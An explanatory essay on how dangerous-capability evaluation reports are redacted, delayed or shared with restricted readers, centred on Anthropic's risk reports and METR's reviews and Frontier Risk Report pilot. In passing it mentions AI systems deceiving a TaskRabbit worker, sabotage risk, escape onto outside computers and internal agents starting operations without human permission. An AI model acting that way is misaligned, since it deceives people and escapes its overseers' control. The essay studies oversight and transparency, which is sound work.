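# Releasing dangerous-capability evaluation reports in stages or in restricted versions

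## What an evaluation report contains and what can be held back

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause severe harm, or help a person do it. The companies that build the most capable models, outside organisations and government institutes all run these tests and write up the results in evaluation reports, which go by names such as system card, model report and risk report. A full report can give attackers or competitors useful information, but if too much is left out, the public has to take the developer's word about the danger. To ease this conflict, report writers can publish a reduced text (the public version) and give selected readers a fuller one (the restricted version), hold some text back and publish it later, or do both.

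### What the tests look for

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), written partly by staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, made an early case for this kind of testing. It focused on harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It listed abilities that could lead to such harm, including finding and exploiting software flaws, helping to make weapons, manipulating people, and escaping onto outside computers. It also distinguished dangerous-capability evaluations, which measure what a model could do, from "alignment" tests, which measure whether it tends to do harm unprompted.

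Testers use several methods. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. In red-teaming, specialists try to make the model behave harmfully in any way they can. An uplift study compares people who have the model with people who have only ordinary tools, such as internet search.

### The parts of a report

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, includes invented examples that show how the parts of a report fit together. One begins with a threat in which a small group, with at most an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000, tries to make a dangerous biological agent. The group's main obstacle is assumed to be laboratory technique, so the test items require the model to troubleshoot a virology experiment.

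A report should then explain the elicitation, meaning how the testers used careful prompts, software tools or further training to draw out the model's full ability. The scores come next, along with human results for comparison. In another of the invented examples, novices score 60%, and the testers decide beforehand that a model scoring below that almost certainly lacks expert-level troubleshooting skill. If a model scores higher, it may have that skill, and the testers have to investigate further.

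Readers also need to know about the safeguards (the trained refusals, filters and monitoring meant to keep users from accessing the dangerous ability) and whether they were active during the test. The conclusion usually concerns a threshold that the developer has set. For example, the blogger thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reproduces OpenAI's conclusions that its recent model GPT-6.2 Astra meets the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity and its "High" thresholds for biology and chemistry and for AI self-improvement. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) instead presents a chain of numbered claims and a list of limitations, followed by an overall assessment of risk.

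A report's length is a poor guide to whether it contains all of this. Google published a 14-page model card and a 217-page safety report for its Gemini 4 Argon model. The same blogger, thezvi, liked the format in *Gemini 4 Argon* but complained about scores that readers could not interpret.

### What publication can cost

This problem is an information hazard. Bostrom (2011) used the term in *Information Hazards* for risks that come from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Shevlane and colleagues applied the idea to evaluations and named four hazards of conducting and reporting them.

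The most obvious risk of this work is that it spreads the capabilities it measures. Results can show that a new kind of attack is possible, and according to a saying about the 1940s, the most valuable secret about the nuclear bomb was that it could work at all. Test questions are useful to anyone who wants to train a model to answer them. Elicitation techniques may work just as well for a malicious user of a similar model. If the testers have deliberately trained a dangerous model for research, that model is a hazard too.

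Results that circulate before a launch can also alert rival developers to a coming product, and a rival that learns it is behind may cut back on safety work to catch up. Shevlane and colleagues suggested that developers tell each other promptly about alignment problems, report when a model has passed certain high thresholds, and withhold other results until deployment.

Publishing the questions can also spoil a test. They may end up in a later model's training data, or a developer could train on them deliberately, and a good result would then mean little. For this reason, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* keeps its questions private and publishes only the results for each model.

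The remaining hazard is harm during the test itself, as when testers used GPT-4 to generate deceptive messages to a TaskRabbit worker. This hazard concerns how evaluations are conducted and has little to do with what goes into the report.

These are possibilities, and Shevlane and colleagues did not estimate how often a published evaluation had helped an attacker or sped up a rival. Developers have not followed the nuclear analogy very far. In its public safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said that the model, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. The existence of the capability is therefore public, at least for cyberattacks, but releasing the underlying detail is still disputed.

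The parts of an evaluation report differ a good deal in how much harm their details could do if published and how much readers would lose without them.

| Part of the report | What publication could cost | What readers lose without it |
|---|---|---|
| Threat considered | Points attackers to a route they had not thought of | Any way to tell whether the test fits the danger |
| Test items | Training material for a dangerous model; a spoiled test | A sense of how hard and how realistic the test is |
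| Elicitation | Techniques that attackers and competitors can copy | Any way to tell a weak model from a weak effort by the testers |
| Scores | Proof that an attack is feasible; news for competitors | The evidence for the conclusion |
| Human comparison | Very little | The scale on which to read a score |
| Safeguards | A guide to what an attacker must get round | Any way to tell a harmless model from a well-guarded one |
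| Conclusion | Little, if general | The claim that everything else supports |

A developer can hardly cite an information hazard as a reason to leave out the human comparison. Deciding what to disclose about elicitation and safeguards is much harder, because the same details are useful to both careful readers and attackers.

In *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025), member companies of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, try to sort the parts of a biological evaluation report into three rough tiers. General methods, main findings and limitations are public. Fully specified threats and detailed methods go to trusted networks of researchers, other developers and government agencies. Specific vulnerabilities and private datasets go only to the few parties who need them in order to act. Many of the experts wanted elicitation details made public, but there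 was no consensus, so the brief suggests that developers might publish something more abstract, such as the hours spent on it.

The tiers also depend on what the testers find. Some experts told the Frontier Model Forum that a developer claiming its model *lacks* a dangerous ability should disclose more, since there is less to hide and outsiders need to check the claim. Once a model has crossed a threshold, the developer may publish little beyond the overall level of risk. This is partly reasonable, because a company has no obvious motive to exaggerate how dangerous its product is. But the case for launching such a model then depends on its safeguards, which are also awkward to describe in public. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) compares the details of defences against malicious staff to the findings of penetration tests (authorised break-in attempts), which companies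 rarely publish. Readers may therefore get the least evidence about the models they are most worried about.

### What, to whom and when

Arguments about publication tend to treat three decisions as one: what to remove, who may read the rest, and when. *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research* (Ovadya and Whittlestone, 2019), a paper on machine-generated audio, video, images and text, separates them. Ovadya and Whittlestone thought that a choice between release and no release was polarising researchers, and they listed options for each decision. The content could be anything from a working system to a paper with few details. The audience could be everyone, people who apply and pass a check, or a trusted community. The timing could depend on a fixed date, a periodic review of the risk, or an outside event such as another group's replication of the work.

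Testers can decide separately what to leave out of a public report, who receives the full version, and when to publish the missing parts. For example, if they discover a way past a model's safeguards, they can cut the method from the public version, send the full text to the developer and a government agency, and restore the passage when the developer has fixed the fault.

The reason for withholding a passage often suggests how long to withhold it. Information that would help a competitor loses most of its value once the model launches. Details of a vulnerability need to be withheld until someone fixes it. Test questions need protection for as long as testers use them, and instructions for making a pathogen may never become safe to publish. A developer that cites a short-lived reason for a permanent redaction should explain why the redaction needs to be permanent.

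A report can also come out in full months after the launch, or on launch day with redactions, such as the name of a virus blacked out of a sample question in a system card. It can be both late and redacted. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, published its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* after the period it covers, and with redactions.

Publishing a report late also does harm, because nobody can use it to question a launch beforehand. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. It could match 31 of them to a published safety result, but only nine of those had the result out by launch, and the other 22 were late. The count includes tests for things like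 toxicity and privacy, and there is no comparable figure for American companies, so it can't be used to rank the two countries. But it shows that the number of published reports can be much higher than the number published in time.

*Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for how to report AI evaluations, recommends that a report include the timeline from test to release and list who received the results at each stage, because readers often cannot work these out for themselves.

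### Restricting the report or restricting the model

A developer can limit who uses a model and still publish a long report about it. Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview, which has a striking ability to find and exploit software vulnerabilities, out of general release. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, the company still published a 244-page model card, its first for a model it was not selling. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Anthropic launched Fable 5 less than three months later, a version for general use with safeguards against misuse. A small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers got Mythos 5, with some of those safeguards lifted. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* refers readers to a single system card for a later pair of models, one general and one restricted. OpenAI also planned to limit GPT-6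 Astra's most advanced cybersecurity capabilities to a group of testers at first, and promised details of its safety testing in the system card at launch.

The opposite happens too. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure at all for 813 of its 857 releases.

Restricting access to the model makes its report somewhat safer to publish, because a reader who learns of a weakness cannot easily try it. The protection is partial because elicitation techniques can carry over to similar models. It is less clear whether to name a vulnerable model, and the Frontier Model Forum brief seems to give conflicting advice. It favours naming a model that is already public, so that outside security experts can help, but advises against publishing which model was tested if the results reveal a vulnerability that could significantly increase biological risk.

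### Who reads a report, and what for

The public mostly needs the conclusion and enough evidence to decide whether to believe it. Few people will read a 200-page report, but journalists and independent experts will read it for them.

Researchers need the methods so they can repeat a test, compare it with others and find its faults. Developers benefit from this too, because testing before a launch is often rushed. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) argues that more public detail would let a wider range of experts suggest improvements.

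Regulators need information they can act on, and some of it is too sensitive to publish. Several laws now require developers to supply this information, but companies' own policies can give them wide discretion over what to share. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examines one developer that aims to inform governments when a model poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. The developer decides what information to include and does not commit to publishing its evaluation reports.

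An external reviewer can read the restricted version and comment on it publicly, which gives people who cannot see it an outside assessment. METR did this in 2025 for a pilot risk report by Anthropic. It received both the redacted and unredacted drafts, and its published review included comments on the redactions. A developer's internal results also help outside testers interpret their own evaluations. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) notes that sharing these results increases the risk to information security.

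Staff need the report to decide whether to train, launch or lock down a model, but even they don't need to see all of it. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* recommends covering insider threats in a separate annex, because a malicious employee could exploit the details of the company's defences.

The many readers of a report want different things, so no single version will suit them all. Whether a restricted or delayed report is good enough depends on two questions.

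A redaction is material if it prevents readers of the public version from judging the conclusion. In one of the invented examples by McCaslin and colleagues, the pathogen's name is removed from the sample question and some 600 words of protocol from the sample answer, but readers can still see what kind of task it is and how difficult it is. Removing the description of elicitation from a report that concludes a model is harmless would be far more serious. However, readers can't tell from the redaction itself whether it hides a pathogen's name or an embarrassing score. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes that when evaluators work inside a company, the developer should have a narrow right to redact sensitive information from their reports. The evaluators would keep editorial control and tell readers whether any redaction is material to the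 conclusions.

The Frontier Model Forum would allow wider sharing of a vulnerability once the developer has patched it, or after a preset time such as 12 months. A patch removes the danger, but the flaw can still be in place after 12 months. Ovadya and Whittlestone thought that slowing the spread of a harmful technique might still be worthwhile if it gave people time to build defences. For the delay to help in this way, people who can build those defences have to know about the problem, so they usually need to read the restricted version before the wider release.

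## Anthropic's risk reports: a redacted public version and outside readers of the full one

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, regularly reports on whether those models could contribute to a catastrophe. It publishes these reports with redactions, and METR has reviewed three of them, in whole or in part.

### The 2025 pilot

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out the company's rules for managing catastrophic risk. The policy is voluntary, and Anthropic revises it often. According to the changelog, Anthropic introduced formal reports on capabilities and safeguards in October 2024 and planned a public page with overviews of them. When it launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it published a redacted report on its safeguards.

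Five months later, Anthropic tried a fuller arrangement with a pilot report on sabotage risk, meaning the risk that a model acting on its own contributes significantly to a later catastrophe. The report argued that this risk was very low for Opus 4. Anthropic (2025) said it removed some passages because they could help people misuse a model, and others because they would reveal commercially sensitive information without enough public benefit to justify it. Technical staff, an internal team that stress-tests the company's safety claims, and METR could read the removed text. The stakes were fairly low, because Anthropic had already decided that Opus 4 fell below the threshold at which its policy would have depended on such a report.

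METR received a draft on 20 August 2025. As METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) explains, Anthropic asked it to judge the proposed redactions by four criteria:

- **Scope:** what kind of information the company removed, and how much.
- **Justification:** whether the reviewer agrees with the reasons that the company gives in public.
- **Balance:** whether the redactions strike a reasonable balance between the company's legitimate interests and society's interest in transparency.
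- **Materiality:** whether any redaction bears on the reviewer's own disagreements with the report.

METR found the redactions relatively small. They covered how Anthropic filters training data and trains its models, how one generation of models differs from the next, and the state of some internal research. Anthropic had marked each redaction in place. METR thought this was worth doing and worth confirming publicly, because it let readers be fairly sure that the rest of the text was intact. METR agreed that the redacted information fit the two stated reasons and that competitors could plausibly have used it. It also considered the redactions a reasonable trade-off, since publishing the details would have done little for transparency or safety.

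Only one set of omissions was material to METR's assessment. Anthropic argued in the report that Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complex tasks and, as part of its case, that the model was not a dramatic leap over an earlier one, Claude Sonnet 3.7. The evidence included an estimate of the growth in "effective compute", a measure of training effort that counts better algorithms as if they were extra computing power. Anthropic left this estimate out of the draft's public version, along with details of how Opus 4 differed from its successor, Opus 4.1. METR recommended adding a summary of the missing information, and Anthropic did so. The final report states that METR saw an estimate of the increase and gives some details of how Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 differ.

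Readers of the public version still don't have the number. They have some assurance because METR, an outside organisation, saw it and found it consistent with the argument. But METR could not directly verify the estimate and relied on Anthropic's arithmetic.

The materiality criterion is also rather narrow as Anthropic worded it, because it covers only redactions that bear on a reviewer's disagreements with the report. If the reviewer agrees with every claim, no redaction meets the criterion, even if the public can't assess the claims without the missing text. METR sensibly went further and asked which redactions mattered to its assessment, whether or not it disagreed with the claims.

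The review improved the report in other ways. An earlier version of METR's comments listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The published version lists three and nine, largely because Anthropic had revised its text. In one case, Anthropic had told METR that an effect of its training methods was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that this might be wrong, and changed parts of the report. METR also wanted to check the company's written answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them, but it had interviewed only one by the time of publication.

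### The rules for redaction

Anthropic did the same in February 2026 with its *Sabotage Risk Report* on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. In it, Anthropic gives the same two reasons for redaction and promises to ask every internal and external reader of the full text whether the redactions are appropriate. METR (2026) received a version that included five passages withheld from the public, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen of its questions.

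In the same month, Anthropic rewrote its policy and published the first of its general Risk Reports, which cover several kinds of catastrophic risk and appear every three to six months. In the report's table of contents, Anthropic replaced the title of one appendix with "Appendix redacted", so readers can see roughly where material is missing but not what it was about. Anthropic later published a separate report on Claude Mythos Preview, in which it repeated its earlier statement about redactions.

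The current rules, in version 3.4 of the policy, took effect on 8 July 2026. Anthropic promises to keep redactions to a minimum and lists four grounds for them:

- **Legal compliance**, which includes export controls, national security restrictions and contracts with other parties.
- **Intellectual property**, which includes technical details of models and training, trade secrets and other confidential business information.
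- **Public safety**, where someone could use the information to cause harm.
- **Privacy** of individuals.

These grounds are broad, and the policy allows others. A company can create a contractual ground for itself by signing a confidentiality clause with a customer. The earlier reports justified commercial redactions by weighing the sensitivity of the information against the public benefit of releasing it, but the intellectual property ground includes no such comparison. The policy leaves that comparison to the external reviewer, if there is one.

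Anthropic must disclose that each redaction exists. It also aims to give a brief reason for each, but warns that many reasons will be very general. The disclosure rule is new in version 3.4, although Anthropic says its previous Risk Report already met it.

The policy provides for several versions of each report.

| Version | Readers | What Anthropic may remove |
|---|---|---|
| Full text | At least 200 employees | Nothing |
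| Reviewer's copy | One or more external reviewers | Only what it must remove to obey the law or protect its legal rights |
| Staff version | All employees with regular clearance | A minimum, for especially sensitive material |
| Public version | Anyone | Anything covered by the four grounds or a similar reason, if it discloses the redaction |

Until July, all employees with regular clearance were entitled to the full text. Anthropic explains that the company is growing and that some information material to its risk assessment is too sensitive to share so widely. This concern is reasonable, but the change weakens a safeguard. The policy relies on employees who have read the full text to object if the public version misleads people. It protects them through anonymous reporting, a ban on retaliation, and a ban on non-disparagement agreements that would stop staff from raising safety concerns.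 Two hundred readers are still a lot of potential objectors, and it would be hard to keep a flat falsehood quiet among them. But the policy doesn't specify how Anthropic will choose them, and people who work on the subject can most easily spot a misleading omission.

### When Anthropic needs an external reviewer

The policy describes external review as an experiment and a practice to "work toward". It requires a review in only two cases. One is a request from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside the company's management that can appoint some of its directors, though the resulting review may be private. The other is a report that both covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted".

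A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the company's threshold for automated AI research. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. It also crosses the threshold if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at twice the normal rate and twice the fastest sustained rate achieved without much help from AI, and automation is plausibly a substantial cause of the doubling.

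A report is significantly redacted if it leaves out information that a reasonable outside safety researcher would consider important in judging the overall risk. The omission must be serious enough that someone who reads only the public version cannot meaningfully assess whether they agree with the conclusions. The Responsible Scaling Officer (the employee in charge of the policy), the chief executive, the board or the Trust decides whether a report meets this definition.

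The policy uses the example of AI progress that normally amounts to a ninefold gain each year, from three times as much computing power multiplied by a threefold improvement in algorithms. Doubling that rate would mean fitting two years of progress into one, so the yearly gain would have to be 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

If Claude helped Anthropic achieve a 30-fold gain in a year, that would be about one and a half times the normal rate, so the model would not count as highly capable unless it could also replace the research staff. If it could not, Anthropic could remove most of the evidence for its risk estimate from the public version, and would need an external review only if the Trust asked for one. Such cuts would be hard to reconcile with Anthropic's promise to minimise redactions, but nobody outside the company could say so.

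If the gain were 81-fold and plausibly due to Claude, the model would be highly capable. Even then, removing a few suppliers' names would not trigger a review, because readers could judge the conclusion without them, but removing the figures that show how fast research was moving probably would.

The definition of "highly capable" covers only automated AI research. If a model crossed Anthropic's separate threshold for helping experts develop new biological weapons, the company could heavily redact the test results without triggering a compulsory review. This gap is strange because biology is where Anthropic has the best safety reasons for redaction, and therefore where the public most needs someone else to read the full text.

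Anthropic also defines the automated-research threshold, which it revised in April 2026 and again in July. The second revision clarifies that a model does not cross the threshold if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. Anthropic argues that the threshold is meant to capture the start of runaway self-improvement, which has proved difficult to define. That may well be right. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi expects any leading developer to modify or find a way around a threshold when a model technically crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He would prefer companies to honour their thresholds even then, since commitments are meant to hold when people find a reason to make an exception.

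When a review takes place, the policy requires Anthropic to send the report to the reviewer within a week of submitting it to the board and the Trust. Anthropic then asks for public comments within 30 days. By that time, the chief executive has already approved the report and made any decisions that depend on it. Anthropic says it will try to move towards finishing the external review before the board and the Trust consider the report, and may require this later.

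Thirty days is also quick compared with the earlier reviews. METR published its review of the pilot 69 days after receiving the draft. For one section of the first Risk Report, 52 days passed between the first confidential materials and the finished reviews.

### A misleading summary of a survey

That section argued that Opus 4.6 and Anthropic's less capable models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR's review, published in May 2026, found a problem that the redaction rules would not have caught.

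Opus 4.6 did so well on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work that they could no longer show the limits of its ability, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The public report stated that no participant believed the model met the threshold.

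According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, five of the 16 people at first gave an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic had disclosed this in the model's system card. After contacting the five, it explained that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. But in correspondence, Anthropic told METR that one of them had never directly answered the question. Anthropic thought this person had clearly been answering something else. METR thought it inaccurate to count a missing answer as a "no". By METR's count, 15 people put the chance below 50% after the follow-up, and one did not answer directly.

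METR had more serious objections to the survey than the one answer out of 16, and several came from reading the questions, which Anthropic had shared privately. The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who put the chance at 40% and one who put it at almost zero would have given the same answer. A finding that nobody put the chance above 50% is poor evidence that the risk is very low. Anthropic also told employees in the opening lines that the survey was one of the main inputs for deciding whether the model had reached a higher level of concern, and the table containing the key question referred to capabilities that "we don't expect to see". Anthropic had followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk. METR had no particular reason to think that these conversations had strongly pressured anyone, but it had seen only summaries of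 them.

METR nonetheless agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, because of other evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the absence of any public report that the model had automated an important field of research. METR would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on what Anthropic presented in the original report.

Some of that other evidence existed only because the model had been on the market for months, so a reviewer deciding before launch could not have used it. METR writes that without outside evidence it would have asked Anthropic for much more information. An external review before launch would be more useful to the public, but it would also be considerably harder to pass using evidence of this kind.

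Anthropic had not asked METR to comment on any redactions in this section. The company had summarised the survey questions, the individual answers and the internal data on research speed instead of including them, so there was no redaction to mark. METR did not assess whether leaving this evidence out was appropriate. The rule that Anthropic must disclose every redaction is useful, but it does not help readers detect evidence that was never included or a summary that is slightly too favourable.

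METR handled the correction well. It expected Anthropic to fix the statement about the survey, so it wrote two reviews, one of the report as it stood and one of the report with the expected changes. It recommends that readers use the first review. METR (2026) had done the same for the Opus 4.6 sabotage report, reviewing both the text of 11 February and a revised text received on 3 March. If METR had published only the later reviews, the process would have looked smoother than it was, and outsiders would not have learned what the original reports got wrong.

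### The August 2026 report

Anthropic published its next general Risk Report on 14 August 2026. The report was 186 pages long, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), and revealed an internal model more capable than Claude Mythos 5. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents as a reason.

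thezvi, who had been sceptical of these reports at first, was impressed by how much Anthropic revealed without having to, including a series of its own mistakes. He attached a condition to this praise, which was that the company was not silently leaving out the worst of it. Readers of the public version have no way to check the condition.

According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic openly redacted at least one entire incident, and a Claude model read the withheld account and gave a judgement. This is a larger redaction than the removal of technical details that METR approved in 2025, because readers can't tell whether the incident was trivial or would have changed their view of the company.

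Having Claude read the full text is a reasonable additional check, but it can't replace an external reviewer. thezvi notes that Claude's review, which Anthropic included in the report, raised one of his own concerns about the company's arguments, so Claude evidently did not avoid criticising them. But the policy requires reviewers to have reasons to be candid and no financial interest in Anthropic, and the company trains Claude, runs it and chooses what to show it. The report also assesses whether Claude models can be trusted in high-stakes settings, and a reader who is unsure about that will not be much reassured by a Claude model's opinion of the redactions.

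The Trust has had the power to request a review from an outside organisation since April 2026, but The Next Web and thezvi both report that it did not use this power for the August report. thezvi thought that the Trust should request a review for the next report at the latest.

The compulsory rule probably did not apply. The report was arguably significantly redacted, since a reasonable safety researcher might well consider a missing incident important. But The Next Web reports Anthropic's view that AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast, which suggests that its models did not count as highly capable. If so, only the Trust could have insisted on a review. The policy's two conditions thus allowed Anthropic to withhold an incident from a report that had raised its estimate of the risk, without any outside organisation having to read the full text.

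### The case against a chosen reviewer

Even when a review happens, one can object that it is a weak check because Anthropic selects the reviewer, decides which internal documents to provide, and requires confidentiality. An organisation that hopes to be invited again has a reason to be gentle, and one with a reputation for harshness may never be invited. During the review of the automated-research section, Anthropic also had a general right to veto publication. It did not use the right, and METR reports that Anthropic made no redactions to the review. But even an unused veto can influence a reviewer, who knows while writing that Anthropic might block an unwelcome text.

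METR read Anthropic's account, asked questions about it and received answers, some in summary form. This is a good way to find weak reasoning and honest mistakes, but it would work much less well if a developer wanted to hide something or was prepared to lie.

The main reply is that no company will give details of its training methods to someone who is free to publish them. People without a confidentiality agreement tend to learn less. After Anthropic disclosed three security incidents involving its models, members of Congress demanded information. A follow-up letter from Rep. Casar's office lists questions that the company had not fully answered, including which models and what period its review of 141,006 test runs had covered, and whether the three incidents were the only ones. METR, which had signed a confidentiality agreement, got answers to questions that were at least as awkward.

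The agreement also restricted METR less than one might expect. In 2025 Anthropic checked the review before publication and changed nothing. METR describes an informal understanding that the check was meant to prevent leaks, not to approve METR's conclusions about safety. In 2026 METR could have told readers if Anthropic had redacted anything from the review. It could also say publicly, throughout the process, that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if Anthropic had blocked publication. In the review that Anthropic allowed it to publish, METR said that the company had misreported a survey and had not adequately supported its conclusion.

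The current policy partly addresses the objection. Anthropic says it will not use reviewers whose revenue, reputation and success depend entirely on it and similar companies, and that the Trust must approve each reviewer. Reviewers must not disclose confidential information, such as a model's architecture, cost or size, but they may otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about Anthropic's conduct during the review. These terms do not allow a general veto. METR wants any future check before publication to cover only redactions.

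The reply makes a convincing case that these reviews have some value, but a weaker one for the situation where a review would matter most. In both the 2025 pilot and the automated-research review, METR agreed that the risk was low, so Anthropic could publish the criticism without having to reconsider a product. Nobody has yet seen what happens when a reviewer reads the full text and concludes that a model the company is already selling is too dangerous. Under the present timetable, that conclusion could come a month or more after the chief executive approved the report.

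## METR's Frontier Risk Report: private reports to four companies, then a public one

In early 2026 METR ran a pilot in which it wrote risk reports itself, rather than commenting on a company's own reports as it does with Anthropic's. It examined the models and practices of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, wrote a confidential report for each company, and then wrote one public report covering all four. The public report is over 300 pages long, according to Neal & Leroy (2026), the law firm that advised METR on the agreements.

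The reports covered the danger from AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) that these companies use internally. METR assessed each company as a whole instead of one model at a time, so it had no launch date to meet and could repeat the exercise periodically. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) argues that this is a much more promising way to assess the risk from misaligned models than studying a single model at launch.

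### From the private reports to the public one

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the reasoning text a model produces before answering). The companies also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast AI was progressing. METR combined this information with the results of its own evaluations and with public sources such as system cards.

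METR then wrote the private reports. Each company decided which non-public facts about itself METR could publish, and METR wrote the public report within those limits. It sent the companies a draft one week before the planned publication date. METR calls this a courtesy notice, not a request for approval, though it made minor edits for accuracy and added some information in response to comments. The report came out on 19 May 2026, 64 days after the end of the period it covers.

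In the pilot, METR wrote each private report for the company it was about. By contrast, when Anthropic sends METR an unredacted risk report, an outsider learns what the company already knows. METR's private reports help a company fix its problems, but no independent reader can compare them with the public report, so the public has only METR's word that its summary is accurate.

### What a company could control

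The companies had no right to approve the public report. They could dispute METR's conclusions but could not make METR change them.

The companies could, however, redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves, which is a broader right than Anthropic's policy gives Anthropic over its own reports. A company could also leave the pilot without public notice until it had approved some of its non-public information for release. METR calls this a silent exit. Because the private reports came before the approvals, a company could read METR's findings before deciding whether to stay.

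Suppose, for example, that five companies join a similar exercise, and the tester gives each company's best internal model the same 20 hacking tasks. The models from companies A, B, C and D complete 2, 3, 3 and 4 tasks, and company E's model completes 18. Company E reads its private report and withdraws, so the public report covers only the other four companies, whose models completed three tasks on average and four at most. With company E included, the average would have been six and the maximum 18.

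Everything in that public report may be true, but it supports only the claim that the best models at four named companies did badly on these tasks. That claim doesn't extend to the industry, or even to all the companies that agreed to the test, and readers don't know that a fifth company took part.

A silent exit therefore weakens reassuring conclusions more than alarming ones. If the tester finds a danger at company D, that finding stands no matter who leaves, but a finding that the danger is limited holds only for the companies that stayed. METR reached both kinds of conclusion. It thought that agents inside the companies could plausibly start a small operation without human permission, but could not make one highly robust against efforts to stop it. If a company were missing, the second conclusion might not hold for all leading developers.

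The terms of METR's pilot allowed companies to leave without public notice, so one could have left even though there is no sign that any did. METR could solve this by naming the participants before testing starts, but some companies might then refuse to join, and one that left for a mundane reason, such as a staff shortage, would look as if it had something to hide. I think these are fair reasons to allow silent exits in a first attempt with no established template.

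It is weaker for a regular exercise, because each new edition would give every company another chance to leave when it had something to hide.

### The redaction summary statement

Near the top of the report, METR states in a one-sentence "redaction summary statement" that, apart from cases noted in the text, the companies redacted nothing "important to our conclusions". METR would have qualified the statement if the redactions had mattered more.

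METR flagged a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it admits was a subjective judgment. Companies removed several interesting details that supported METR's main claims, and METR did not flag these removals. So when a claim has little support, readers can't tell whether there was little evidence or a company removed some of it. Anthropic's 2025 pilot report was better in this respect because Anthropic had marked every redaction where it occurred.

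The statement also depends on which conclusions METR chose to draw. A reader who wants to know which of the four companies is most careless needs different details, and METR deliberately avoided inviting comparisons between them.

METR also held back in other ways, which readers know about only because METR described them. It set a relatively high bar for challenging redactions, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its assessment. Such omissions are not redactions, so the statement doesn't cover them. Dropping a claim that lacks solid support is good practice, but METR acknowledges that its need for good relationships with the companies influenced its decisions. According to its *Featured Research* page, METR takes no payment for this work, though companies have given it access and tokens (free use of their models).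 A reader who commented on the report's summary thought the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation, which is probably true of any voluntary scheme.

### The GPT-5 evaluation

METR used to have less freedom. It did its early work on GPT-4 and Claude entirely under non-disclosure agreements, and later asked people not to describe that work as an audit. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI reviewed the report before publication.

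On the forum LessWrong, Lucas Sato, a METR employee, listed what the published version left out:

- further details and exact wording from an "assurance checklist"
- some longer extracts from the model's reasoning
- some context about an interim report that METR had shared with OpenAI on 1 August.

Sato wrote that none of this affected METR's conclusions or tone. He considered the review reasonable for a public document that METR did not intend as a robust form of oversight.

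These cuts seem minor, and companies may well have removed more from the Frontier Risk Report. The important change is that a company in the 2026 pilot could withhold a fact but could not block METR's opinion of it. A company with a right of approval can hold up a whole report over a sentence that contains nothing confidential. Silent exit gave back some of this power, because a company that could not rewrite a private report it disliked could still leave before METR published the company's non-public information.

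### Access to the model, information and time

METR's access in the pilot was wide in some respects but otherwise ordinary. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* classifies access into access to the model, access to information about it, and time for testing.

| Kind of access | Least | Most | METR's 2026 pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | None before release | Full access to the model's internal workings, with the ability to train it further | Internal models, with raw chains of thought |
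| Information | Very little | Training data, safeguards, internal test results and plans for deployment | Capabilities, internal use, monitoring and the pace of progress |
| Time | None before release | More than 20 business days | An assessment window of four weeks, independent of any launch |

In the taxonomy, testers have "black-box" access when they can send a model questions and read its answers, even if they also see its chains of thought. "Grey-box" access adds some of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words, and "white-box" access adds the rest of them. METR's description suggests that its access to the models was black-box, although it received far more information than testers with such access usually do.

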